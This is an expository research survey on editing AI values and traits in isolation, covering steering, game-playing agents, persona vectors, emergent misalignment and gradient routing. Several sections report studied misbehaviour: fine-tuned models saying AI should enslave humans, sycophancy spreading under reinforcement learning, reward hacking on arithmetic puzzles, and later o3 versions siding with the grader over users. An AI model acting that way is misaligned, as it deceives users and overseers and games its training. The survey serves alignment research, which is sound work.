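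Conditional steering applies the vector only to relevant inputs. Siu and colleagues tested a version that steers only when the prompt's activations are similar enough to a reference vector. For refusal, this was as effective as steering without safeguards and had far fewer side effects. It worked less well for bias, because questions about bias resembled ordinary instructions and the similarity test often gave the wrong result. Side effects can also still occur on the inputs that are steered. Llama became more biased and less moral when the researchers used conditional steering to make it contradict a supplied text less often.

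Nonlinear methods let the push change as the activation moves. Abootorabi and colleagues tried one that rotates the activation without changing its length and another that moves it along a curved path. The resulting shifts matched the value circle less closely than those from CAA, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.27 compared with 0.46. These correlations measure the pattern of the shifts, not their size, so they don't show whether nonlinear steering causes less leakage. Ogasawara and colleagues suggest that nonlinear steering might reduce the remaining interference, but they didn't test this.

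### How separable are values?

Values seem to be only partly separable. Steering can change a model's values while leaving most of its reasoning and general knowledge intact, and the better methods confine much of the unintended change to closely related values. But those are often the values an editor most wants to separate, such as flattery and kindness, and no method here separated them completely.

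Steering one value without moving any other isn't always a sensible goal. In a dilemma between obeying a rule and enjoying oneself, a model that gives more weight to conformity must give less to pleasure, at least in its choice. *VALUEFLOW* (2026), which set target strengths for several of Schwartz's values together, found that conformity often overpowered hedonism when a model was supposed to express both. A lower hedonism score on a dilemma between the two values is an entailed change, but it would be a collateral change if the model also stopped recommending a good restaurant to someone who had broken no rule and neglected no duty.

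## Can a goal or a character trait be changed by itself?

Small networks trained to play games are useful for testing edits to goals because it is easy to see where the player is heading. Researchers have redirected the player by changing a few activations, sometimes only one. However, most of these edits changed how the network represented its surroundings, or the route it took, rather than the goal. Character traits in language models are easy to change, but changing them tends to alter other behaviour unintentionally.

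### Cheese in a maze

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network of 3.5 million parameters that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning to find cheese in mazes. Reinforcement learning makes actions more likely when they lead to a reward. During training the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese is somewhere else, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the two, it reached the cheese 71 per cent of the time. It was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was close by, and three measures of distance predicted its choice with 82 per cent accuracy.

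Halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid laid over the maze. Eleven of these channels have high values where the cheese is. To check that the network uses them, Mini and colleagues replaced their activations with those from another maze. If the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the network's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40 per cent of cases. If it was in the same place, the move still changed in 11 per cent, so the channels also carry a little information besides the location of the cheese.

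The researchers then set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value. The agent often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, but the redirection was incomplete. On 13-by-13 mazes, the typical probability of each step along the direct path to the chosen square was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. If every step had that probability, the agent would follow a ten-step path without deviating 1.3 or 2.6 per cent of the time, respectively. Squares far from the usual route to the top-right corner were the hardest to target. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in ways the researchers didn't find.

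They also made a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese, with the agent at the starting square both times. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese. This has to work at the starting square, because the subtraction yields exactly the activations of a maze without cheese. Elsewhere it works only if the cheese adds roughly the same term to the activations wherever the agent stands, so the result is some evidence of additive structure. Adding the vector had no effect on cheese-seeking. Adding a vector for the top-right corner drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away. When the researchers subtracted the cheese vector and added the corner vector at the same time, both effects appeared without interfering with each other.

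The edits that Mini and colleagues describe as retargeting the network's goals seem closer to changes of belief. An agent that walks to an empty square because its activations mark cheese there is still looking for cheese, and the researchers note that subtracting the cheese vector often amounts to stopping the network from perceiving the cheese. The corner vector has the same limitation, because it comes from comparing mazes whose reachable corners are in different places. A change of goal would make the agent register the cheese correctly but pass it by and go to something else.

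### Another route to the same target

In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable, and good play requires planning. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on a network that plays Sokoban. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square, and another predicted the direction from which the agent would next arrive there. Together the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait for a few moves before acting, as one would expect if the network was still planning.

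To change a plan, they added the probes' vectors to the activations. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, marked the squares on the short route as "never", and added the vector for the direction of the first step on the long route. Edits to the last of the network's three layers redirected the agent to the long route in 98.8 per cent of attempts and redirected boxes in 80.6 per cent. With random vectors of similar size, the figures were 27.8 and 4.1 per cent. Edits to the first layer redirected boxes in only 56.2 per cent of attempts. The "never" marks had to be added again at every move.

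An attempt counted as a success only if the agent went on to solve the level. The successful edits were therefore clean in one important respect, because the agent kept its goal and skill but took a worse path to the goal.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that the plans of a network of the same design can be read directly from its channels, without a probe. Of its 96 channels, 59 are "path channels", which hold planned movements, typically in one direction per channel. When the researchers wiped what the path channels had carried over from earlier moves, the solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Wiping a random 37 of them lowered it by 41.3 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the 37 other channels. Editing the channels directly also worked better than using probes to change the agent's next move.

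| What the editor changed | Channels edited directly | Probe vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Planned box movements | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Planned agent movements | 53.2% | 20.7% |

The figures for agent movements are low partly because those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves when it was pushing one.

The study also shows where the goal is. The network builds a plan by extending routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. A few channels mark the targets, so an editor could perhaps send a box to an empty square by writing a false target there, much like the false cheese. The rule that boxes belong on targets lies in the weights that start a route at every target, not in a channel of its own, so an editor who wanted the network to keep boxes off targets would have to change those weights. The weights that extend routes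 can be adjusted without changing the goal. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but multiplying these weights by 1.4 allowed it to solve a 40-by-40 level.

### Retargeting the search

Some alignment researchers hope to exploit this kind of separation in much more capable systems. If an AI chooses its actions by searching for ways to reach a goal, an editor might leave the search alone and replace the goal. This proposal goes by the name of "retargeting the search". The essay *the pointer resolution problem* sets out the steps:

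1. Find the AI's internal concept for whatever it ought to aim at, such as the user's intention.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search so that it aims at that concept.

This approach is appealing because the AI would already have learned a concept of what its users intend, so the editor would only have to point to that concept instead of describing human values.

For this to work, the goal has to be an input to the search, stored where an editor can overwrite it. The right concept also has to exist in a precise enough form. This is doubtful according to the essay, since a concept that corresponds to what we care about could still be very fuzzy. Finally, the search has to work about as well for the new goal as it did for the old one.

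Chess engines show why that last condition can fail. A strong engine such as Stockfish combines a general search with shortcuts for judging which positions are likely to win. If someone wanted it to keep as many pawns as possible instead, the search would still run, but the judgements about winning would no longer help, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. Other knowledge, such as how the pieces move or that losing them narrows one's options, is useful for many goals. So a system may be partly retargetable, losing more skill the more its ability depends on shortcuts for the old goal.

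The game networks meet these conditions only in part. Each has a place where an editor can write a location that later layers will usually act on, but neither has a place for a goal such as "avoid cheese" or "keep the boxes apart".

There is less evidence about language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) probed a language model as it navigated a grid towards a goal. The activations contained a coarse map of the agent's and the goal's positions, and the agent's moves were broadly consistent with it. But the model encoded the map non-linearly, so adding a fixed vector may not be enough to move the goal. As the model reasoned, the activations also shifted from spatial information towards the choice of the next move, so an editor who found the goal before the reasoning started might not find it in the same form afterwards.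 These results don't rule out a goal that can be overwritten, but nobody has located one in a language model the way Taufeeque and colleagues located plans.

Anyone can give a language model a new goal by typing it in a prompt, but the prompt doesn't determine whether the model will cut corners, flatter the user or hide its mistakes in pursuing that goal. Those tendencies come from training, and the evidence suggests that they are hard to change one at a time.

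### Insecure code and general malice

In early 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a coding request with insecure code and doesn't mention the security holes. The fine-tuned model then sometimes recommended harmful acts or said that AI should enslave humans, even when the questions had nothing to do with programming. It gave answers like these about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of open-ended questions, while the original model never did. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

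According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on that study, the effect was most pronounced in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the training examples contained secure code, or when they contained insecure code presented as educational. The educational examples are the important control because the assistant writes equally insecure code in them, but for a user who has asked for it. Learning to write insecure code therefore cannot be what makes the model malicious. An assistant that inserts a security hole without telling the user is careless or hostile, and the model seems to have learned that character along with the code.

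In 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up dangerous sports, in models as small as half a billion parameters. Some of their models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time. The effect therefore isn't specific to code or to one company's model.

### One direction behind the change

If narrow training changes a model's character, the change might appear as a shift in its activations. Soligo and colleagues looked for this shift by subtracting a fine-tuned model's average activations for aligned answers from its average for misaligned ones. Removing the resulting direction from the activations eliminated most of the misbehaviour. Removing the same direction also reduced misbehaviour in models trained to misbehave on different data, so training on medicine and on sport had apparently shifted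 the model's activations in the same direction.

Researchers at OpenAI reached a similar conclusion with sparse autoencoders. They compared which features were active in GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning, and found one they named the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it is most active on the words of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in a misaligned model reduced them. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples also realigned the misaligned model, which would be surprising if the harmful fine-tuning had rewritten its values one by one.

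Chen and colleagues, in *Persona Vectors* (2025), automated the search for such directions. Given the name and description of a trait, such as malice, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up, a language model writes prompts that encourage the trait and prompts that discourage it. The persona vector is the difference between the studied model's average activations under the two sets of prompts. When they fine-tuned models on a variety of flawed datasets, how far a model's activations moved along a vector was closely correlated with how strongly the model then showed the trait.

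A developer can use the vectors to deal with an unwanted trait in two ways. The first is to subtract the vector whenever the trained model is running, but in these experiments that also lowered scores on MMLU, the broad knowledge test. The second, preventative steering, is to *add* the unwanted vector during fine-tuning and stop adding it afterwards. If, for example, the training examples call for 10 units of malice and the vector supplies 9, fine-tuning has to build only 1 unit into the weights, and only that unit remains once the vector is removed. Chen and colleagues found that this limited the unwanted trait and preserved general ability better than subtraction did. However, the developer has to name the trait in advance, and the method would work equally well against a trait that the training was supposed to teach.

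In these results, researchers can find a single direction for a trait with a few hundred prompts and push a model along it either way. But the same direction also affects what the model says about medicine, money and human beings in general. This severe functional coupling makes narrow changes difficult.

### Bad advice about medicine only

A narrow change is nevertheless possible. In follow-up work, Soligo, Turner and colleagues trained a model to give bad medical advice but behave normally otherwise. They did this by penalizing any change to the model's predicted probabilities on other subjects. Mixing good advice on those subjects into the training data did not produce the same result.

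The broad version was easier to learn, however. It fitted the medical examples better for a given size of weight change, and when the researchers removed the penalty and kept training, the narrow model drifted towards general misalignment.

An invented model with two weights shows why this might happen. Let the amount of bad advice about medicine be

3a + b

where a is the strength of a general bad character and b is the strength of a habit confined to medicine. On every other subject the amount is 3a. The general weight has the factor of 3 because the model already has a well-developed representation of bad characters, whereas it has to build the medical habit almost from nothing. Training moves each weight in proportion to its effect, so a step might raise a by 3 and b by 1. Bad advice about medicine rises by 3 × 3 + 1 = 10, and bad advice about everything else rises by 9.

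A penalty on the other subjects keeps a at zero. The model can then reach 10 only by raising b by 10. That change is about three times as long as the first one, which raised a by 3 and b by 1 and has length √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.2. If the penalty is removed, any further training for bad medical advice raises a three times as fast as b.

So the broad spread depends on which representations the model already has and on what the developer penalises, and isn't a logical consequence of the training data. This makes targeted editing look more feasible than the original experiments suggested, but the penalty needs examples of the behaviour to be preserved, like the retain set in unlearning. Those examples are easy to supply for a model that should change only in medicine, but would be much harder to supply for one that should lose its flattery and keep its tact, because flattery and tact occur in the same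 conversations.

### Traits that spread without being rewarded

In fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and a grader scores them. A common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), generates several answers to each prompt, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Because a rewarded answer has many properties besides the one that earned the reward, a developer who expects more precise control over what the model learns than fine-tuning gives may not get it.

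Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation that George Price devised for evolutionary biology. Let s be the amount of some trait in an answer, and ω the factor by which one training step changes that answer's probability. An answer that becomes 20 per cent more likely has ω = 1.2. The average of the trait after the step is the average of ωs before it, and the average of ω has to be 1 because the probabilities still add up to 1. It follows that

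change in the average trait = average of ωs − average of s = covariance of ω and s

A trait therefore spreads if the answers that show it are, on the whole, the ones that training makes more likely, whether or not the grader takes the trait into account.

Suppose that half of a model's answers are correct, that only correctness earns a reward, and that a training step multiplies the probability of correct answers by 1.2 and of wrong ones by 0.8. Suppose also that 60 per cent of the correct answers agree with a suggestion from the user, compared with 20 per cent of the wrong ones. Before the step, 40 per cent of all answers agree with the user. Afterwards the figure is

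0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44%

although nobody rewarded agreement. If correct and wrong answers had agreed with the user equally often, nothing would have changed.

Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt reported that another person had suggested one of four options, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was right. When the suggestions were right at least half of the time, 1,600 training questions were enough to make the models follow almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. A random suggestion would be right a quarter of the time, so these were useful hints, and copying them is an easier way to earn rewards than doing the arithmetic.

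The equation's estimates closely tracked the measured rise in sycophancy. The equation follows from the definitions and would hold for any training method, so this match shows that the estimates from samples were accurate but doesn't explain why particular answers became more likely. They might do so for two different reasons. In the example, agreement spread because it happened to coincide with correct answers, and a developer could prevent that by making the suggestions random. But ω also covers answers that the model never gave in training. A network uses the same weights for many prompts, so reinforcing one answer changes the probability of others, as it did with insecure code. Making the suggestions random would not prevent this.

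The essay *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* treats a model's motivations as high-level features that lie between the input and the choice of words, much like the toxic persona feature. It discusses the hypothesis that training reinforces these features along with the answers they help produce. Under this hypothesis, if two models gave the same correct answer, one through a feature for helpfulness and the other through a feature for pleasing the grader, the same reward would strengthen a different character in each.

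When a trait is measured in activations instead of answers, the equation has a second term, because training can change how strongly the network represents the trait for the same text. A direction that represented sycophancy before training may represent something slightly different afterwards. Soubki and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring activations at one layer and training only the layers above it. Someone editing a model who relies on a persona vector through a long training run lacks this protection and may need to estimate the vector again.

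How common a trait is at the outset matters too, since training can reinforce only what the model tries. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) estimates the push that a behaviour receives from each batch of training as

constant × share of answers showing the behaviour × their average advantage

where the advantage is how far an answer's reward exceeds the average for its group. With the same advantage, a behaviour found in 10 per cent of answers gets ten times the push of one found in 1 per cent. Across 318 training runs, the report's developers found that the starting share and the advantage together predicted what reinforcement learning would do to a behaviour more accurately than the starting share alone. This suggests a cheap precaution. A developer can look for unwanted traits before reinforcement learning begins, and check whether the answers that show them tend to score well.

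In December 2026 Teun van der Weij and colleagues proposed a more general account, trait selection decomposition. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents it as a way to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can address the cause of a misaligned trait, not just its symptoms. One prediction is that more varied training, with the same total computing, favours strategies that work in every environment, such as reward-seeking, in which the model works out what the grader rewards and produces it.

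Suppose a model trains for 1,000 steps, and a strategy's weight grows by about 1% in each step where it is rewarded. Reward-seeking starts out a thousand times rarer than the honest habit suited to each task. With a single task, both grow about 20,000-fold, so reward-seeking stays a thousand times rarer. With ten tasks, each honest habit is rewarded in only 100 steps and grows less than threefold, while reward-seeking is rewarded in all 1,000 and ends up several times more common than any honest habit. (This ignores the disadvantage a rare strategy has because the model seldom tries it.) *Physics of RL*, an essay that explores the same question with a toy model, finds that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate, however unlikely it is at the start.

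Whether this happens in real models is uncertain. Earlier in 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of reinforcement learning and used synthetic documents to teach each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. The later versions sided more often with the grader. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in both training and size, so the second result doesn't refute the first. But because the results differ, a developer can't tell whether reinforcement learning has made a particular model more of a reward-seeker without testing it.

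## Can models be trained so that later edits are cleaner?

Most of the edits described so far start from a finished model. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), such models aren't organised for surgical removal. Ordinary training adjusts weights only to improve predictions, so there is little reason to expect it to keep subjects apart. A developer could instead control where the model stores knowledge as it learns. This works fairly well for a subject such as biology, but a value would be harder to isolate.

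### What unlabelled data can't reveal

Researchers call a representation disentangled if changing one underlying factor, such as the size of an object in a picture, changes only one part of the representation. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer et al., 2018) proved that no method can guarantee such a representation from unlabelled data alone.

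Suppose pictures vary in brightness b and size s, which are independent and follow the same bell curve around zero. Now define

u = (b + s)/√2 and v = (b − s)/√2

The numbers u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Either pair of numbers describes every picture completely, so we can't tell from the pictures which pair is the real one. But changing the brightness alone changes both u and v. Locatello and colleagues show that any set of two or more independent continuous factors has infinitely many alternatives like this, in which each new number depends on every original factor.

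The theorem does not rule out methods that make a correct assumption about the data. Peng and colleagues' uniqueness proof for sparse directions depends on such an assumption. For example, if most pictures had only one non-zero factor, describing them would take one non-zero number with b and s but two with u and v, so a preference for sparse descriptions would correctly select b and s.

Without a suitable assumption, whether a model learns a disentangled representation is largely a matter of luck. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven sets of simple pictures. The random starting weights and the training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. The longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), points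 out that even with labels, the standard scores can differ on which models are disentangled.

A little supervision can be enough to recover the factors. If two pictures have the same brightness but differ in size, b stays the same while u and v both change, which reveals b as a real factor. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) proves that the factors can be recovered from such pairs, apart from their order and scale, if they are continuous and relate smoothly and reversibly to the pictures. For each factor, there must also be two pairs in which it is the only factor that stays fixed in both. The method needs only the number of factors that changed, not their identities, according to *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023), which also describes training on a few fully labelled examples. In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*,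 Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) work out what one can guarantee from labels for some of the factors, from pairs that match on a factor, and from pairs ranked by a factor, such as which picture is brighter.

### Reserving part of the network

Gradient routing uses labels to decide which weights each piece of training data can change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, used it to remove knowledge from language models in three steps:

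1. **Expand:** add new hidden units to some of the layers.
2. **Route:** train the model from scratch. On chosen words in the forget set, reduce or block changes to the original units in those layers, so that the new units do most of the learning.
3. **Ablate:** delete the new units, then fine-tune briefly on other text to repair the damage.

One test of routing used a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, with stories that mention trees or forests as the forget set. When some of those stories had no label, routing removed more than filtering, which leaves the labelled stories out of training. But routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

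Deleting the reserved units can harm a model's general performance as much as its performance on the targeted topic. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology in a 0.7-billion-parameter model, and deleting the reserved units then raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general web text. After 32 steps of fine-tuning on web text and an attempt to restore the virology with two documents, the damage was greater on virology, where the loss was 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 on web text.

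*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) develops a less disruptive version, selective gradient masking. The original method blocks gradients at the activations, which also distorts the updates to earlier layers and still lets the forget set alter some shared weights. Selective gradient masking calculates every gradient as usual, then zeroes the gradients of the weights that shouldn't change.

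Shilov and colleagues trained a model of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology as the forget set. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP hidden units in each layer. The table shows what happens in the forward pass, which computes the prediction, and the backward pass, which computes the gradients.

| Training text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights that change |
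|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | As usual | Gradients of all unreserved weights set to zero | Reserved only |
| Labelled as not biology | Reserved weights set to zero | As usual | Unreserved only |
| Unlabelled | As usual | As usual | All |

The procedure in the second row trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved weights. They used a random tenth of the non-biology articles for this procedure and treated the others as unlabelled. After training, they permanently set the reserved weights to zero.

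Unlabelled articles can also contain biology, and they update every weight, but most of that biology still seems to end up in the reserved weights, which Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Suppose a reserved weight a and an ordinary weight b both contribute to recalling a fact, and recall is perfect when a + b = 1. Labelled articles change only a, raising it to 0.9. When the same fact appears in an unlabelled article, the remaining error is 0.1. Training splits the correction equally between the two weights, so b reaches only 0.05, which is all that remains when the developer deletes a. If the developer had filtered out the labelled articles instead, the ordinary weights would have learned the whole fact from the unlabelled ones.

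Shilov and colleagues measured the leak in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the knowledge to be deleted. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, about 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled amount. The leak shrank as model size increased from 8 to 64 million parameters, but all of these models are tiny by current standards.

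They measured how much removing biology worsened the model by calculating how much less computing an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. The neighbouring subjects are medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

| Method | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5–6% |
| Filtering out biology | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
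| Filtering out biology and its neighbours | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |

The negative figures arise because the computing saved by filtering was used to train on more general text. The 38 per cent is harder to interpret. Some of it is probably the intended removal of biology that appears in medical articles, and some may be unintended damage to the models' knowledge of medicine.

The removal was much harder to reverse than ordinary unlearning. Restoring the model's normal performance on biology took 350 steps of retraining, about the same as for the filtered models, compared with 50 steps after RMU, the method that replaces activations with noise. However, strict masking also made the model poor at biology before the deletion, with a compute penalty of 85 per cent. Letting biology articles change some of the shared weights cut the penalty to 30 per cent, and deletion still removed most of the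 model's knowledge of biology.

### Testing entanglement directly

Wybitul and colleagues used selective gradient masking to test whether entanglement causes collateral damage. They trained six models with the same design and reserved weights as Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia model. They applied masking for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of the training steps and used ordinary training for any steps before that. They never deleted the reserved weights, so the masking served only to separate biology from the rest of what the models learned.

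To check the separation, they took 1,024 texts from each domain and averaged the final-layer activations to get one vector per text. They then compared the resulting clouds of points using three measures:

- Zhao and colleagues' entanglement score;
- maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the clouds' averages after a non-linear transformation;
- the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares how the clouds are distributed along many random directions.

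All three showed biology separating further from general knowledge as masking increased, with the biggest jump between 40 and 60 per cent. Biology separated from its neighbouring subjects about two-thirds as much as it did from general knowledge. The neighbouring subjects also moved away from general knowledge, but only a quarter to a third as much as biology did.

Wybitul and colleagues then made every model unlearn biology using weighted gradient ascent, RMU (both described earlier) and weight divergence regularisation, which trains on the retain set while pushing the weights as far as possible from their starting values. They tried four to six settings for each method, with five runs of each, and compared the models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. The table shows how much more the unmasked model lost than the most disentangled ones (those with at least 60 per cent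 masking).

| Unlearning method | Loss of general knowledge | Loss of neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times as much | About 4 times as much |
| RMU | About 4 times as much | No clear difference |
| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times as much | Slightly more |

The result is clearest for gradient ascent. With weight divergence regularisation, the margins of error overlapped for both kinds of knowledge. RMU did so little damage to general knowledge in any model that a fourfold difference is small in absolute terms, and the model with only 20 per cent masking did about as well as the most disentangled ones. The neighbouring subjects were a hard test because none of the methods trained on them, so nothing protected them.

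This is the best evidence so far that entanglement causes collateral damage, since the data and the unlearning methods were the same for every model. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking may have changed more than entanglement. Masking also concentrates biology in a small set of weights, and it may have changed how much biology the models knew. Shilov and colleagues' strictly masked model was poor at biology before any deletion, so the same rise in loss may not mean the same amount of forgetting. There was also only one model at each level of masking.

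### Modules, sinks and sparse weights

Other designs separate several subjects at once. The older DEMix design gives each subject its own expert, a separate MLP block used only for that subject's text. This separation prevents absorption. When Cloud and colleagues left some of the forget stories unlabelled, the other expert learned about forests from them, and deleting the forest expert made the model better at those stories. Experts for small subjects also have to learn basic language from very little text.

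*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems with a large shared core and a small module for each special subject. Text on a special subject always updates that subject's module but updates the core only some of the time. In a model of 800 million parameters with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, switching off modules gave results close to training separate models on filtered data. Training five such models would have taken five times as much computing. When only half of the data was labelled, the modular model was as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through training. The filtered model was as good as an ordinary model 85 per cent of the way through. The extra modules made the active part of each MLP block at most 10 per cent larger.

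*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) separates much smaller pieces. The authors trained a one-billion-parameter model on about six million Wikipedia articles. Each MLP block had 500 shared hidden units and a pool of 8,000 "sinks". Each article switched on its own random set of 100 sinks, so two articles share an average of only 1.25 (100 × 100 / 8,000). Every article updates the shared units, which disturbs any fact that only one article states. There is far less interference in the sinks, so they learn such a fact first and leave little error for the shared units to correct.

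Switching off an article's sinks removed most of the facts found only in that article and preserved those that other articles also stated, much as retraining without the article did. Two standard unlearning methods damaged related facts about as fast as the facts they targeted. The model performed about as well as an ordinary one on four general tests, averaging 56.0 per cent against 55.5. These results suggest that the trade-off between overlap and generalisation is avoidable when shared knowledge and one-off facts can be stored separately. However, someone has to define the sources before training, and the model can recall facts found only in one article only when that article's sinks are on.

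Weight-sparse training relies on an assumption instead of labels. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most of a model's weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. The circuits that performed simple programming tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. One circuit that closes a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark needed nine connections. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far larger than the share in ordinary models.

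Smaller circuits should make it easier to see what else an edit will affect, but Gao and colleagues mainly measured circuit size, not the side effects of edits. Some concepts were still spread over units that also had other functions. The models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

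### From a subject to a value

Unlike a topic such as biology, a value has no articles of its own for a classifier to label, but it does show in behaviour. Cloud and colleagues tried routing behaviour in a small grid world where an agent could walk to a diamond or a ghost. They wanted it to seek only diamonds. The network had one expert for each destination, and when the researchers could see which square the agent had reached, only the matching expert learned from that attempt. Using the diamond expert alone then produced an agent that went for diamonds. With labels available 5 per cent of the time, it did about as well as other methods with six times as many labels. An agent trained with ordinary rewards and penalties learned to avoid ghosts when supervised but not otherwise.

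Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied the idea to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its developers did not intend. They trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles that it could either solve or cheat on, with a detector that recognised only one kind of cheating. They added two small sets of weights to the model. Answers the detector flagged updated only the "forget" set, and all others updated both. They also trained the model, without the forget set, on separate programming problems.

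Penalising flagged answers instead stopped the detectable kind of cheating, but the model cheated in another way on about 26 per cent of puzzles. With routing, deleting the forget set left almost no cheating of any kind, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. Deleting the same weights after training without routing left cheating at about 22 per cent.

The undetected kinds of cheating hardly arose in this experiment, because the detectable kind already earned the reward, so this result doesn't show that the forget set absorbed them. They did arise in some toy tasks with a much smaller model, and deletion suppressed them too, but Ward and colleagues describe their evidence for absorption as weak. Routing also often somewhat reduced performance on the intended task, perhaps because useful skills ended up in the deleted weights.

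In a further test, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with routing refused to cheat even when prompted to, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated about 30 per cent of the time. Ward and colleagues note that this refusal may be undesirable because the model no longer follows instructions. If the goal were only to stop unprompted cheating, the refusal would be a collateral change.

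Flattery would be harder to route than cheating, because whether an answer cheats is usually a matter of fact, while experts disagree widely about what counts as sycophancy. Absorption can make up for missing labels but not for wrong ones. If labelers mark tact as flattery, the reserved weights will learn tact too, and deleting them will remove it. Cloud and colleagues' method can route single words, which might work for gushing praise, but flattery that consists of leaving out a criticism has no word to route. Masking also needs examples that don't involve the target value, and these would be scarce for kindness because most conversations call for some.

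Pairs of responses are a more promising form of supervision. A developer could write two equally tactful replies to the same essay, one more flattering than the other, and route only the difference. The theorem about pairs suggests that the collection would need to include warm replies without flattery and cold replies with it, because if flattery and warmth always rise and fall together, comparing replies cannot separate them. Warm replies without flattery were rare in Ogasawara and colleagues' examples.

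Even good labels would not remove functional coupling. Roland and colleagues warn that when a wanted and an unwanted ability overlap substantially, clean separation may be impossible by any method, and the same presumably holds for values. They also don't know whether later training, such as instruction tuning, would erode the separation. Such erosion would matter more for values than for biology, because much of a chatbot's character comes from this later training. Ward and colleagues' approach is less vulnerable to this problem because it adds the reserved weights during that stage.

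Deleting a module may also be too crude when a developer wants to reduce a value, not remove it. Roland and colleagues found that they could gradually turn a module up from zero to full strength, which restored performance on its subject and left core performance unchanged. A flattery module might work the same way, but none of these studies built one. Wybitul and colleagues' design would be a good way to test this. Researchers could train several models with flattery routed for different shares of training, reduce flattery by the same amount in each, and measure how much warmth and tact each model lost.
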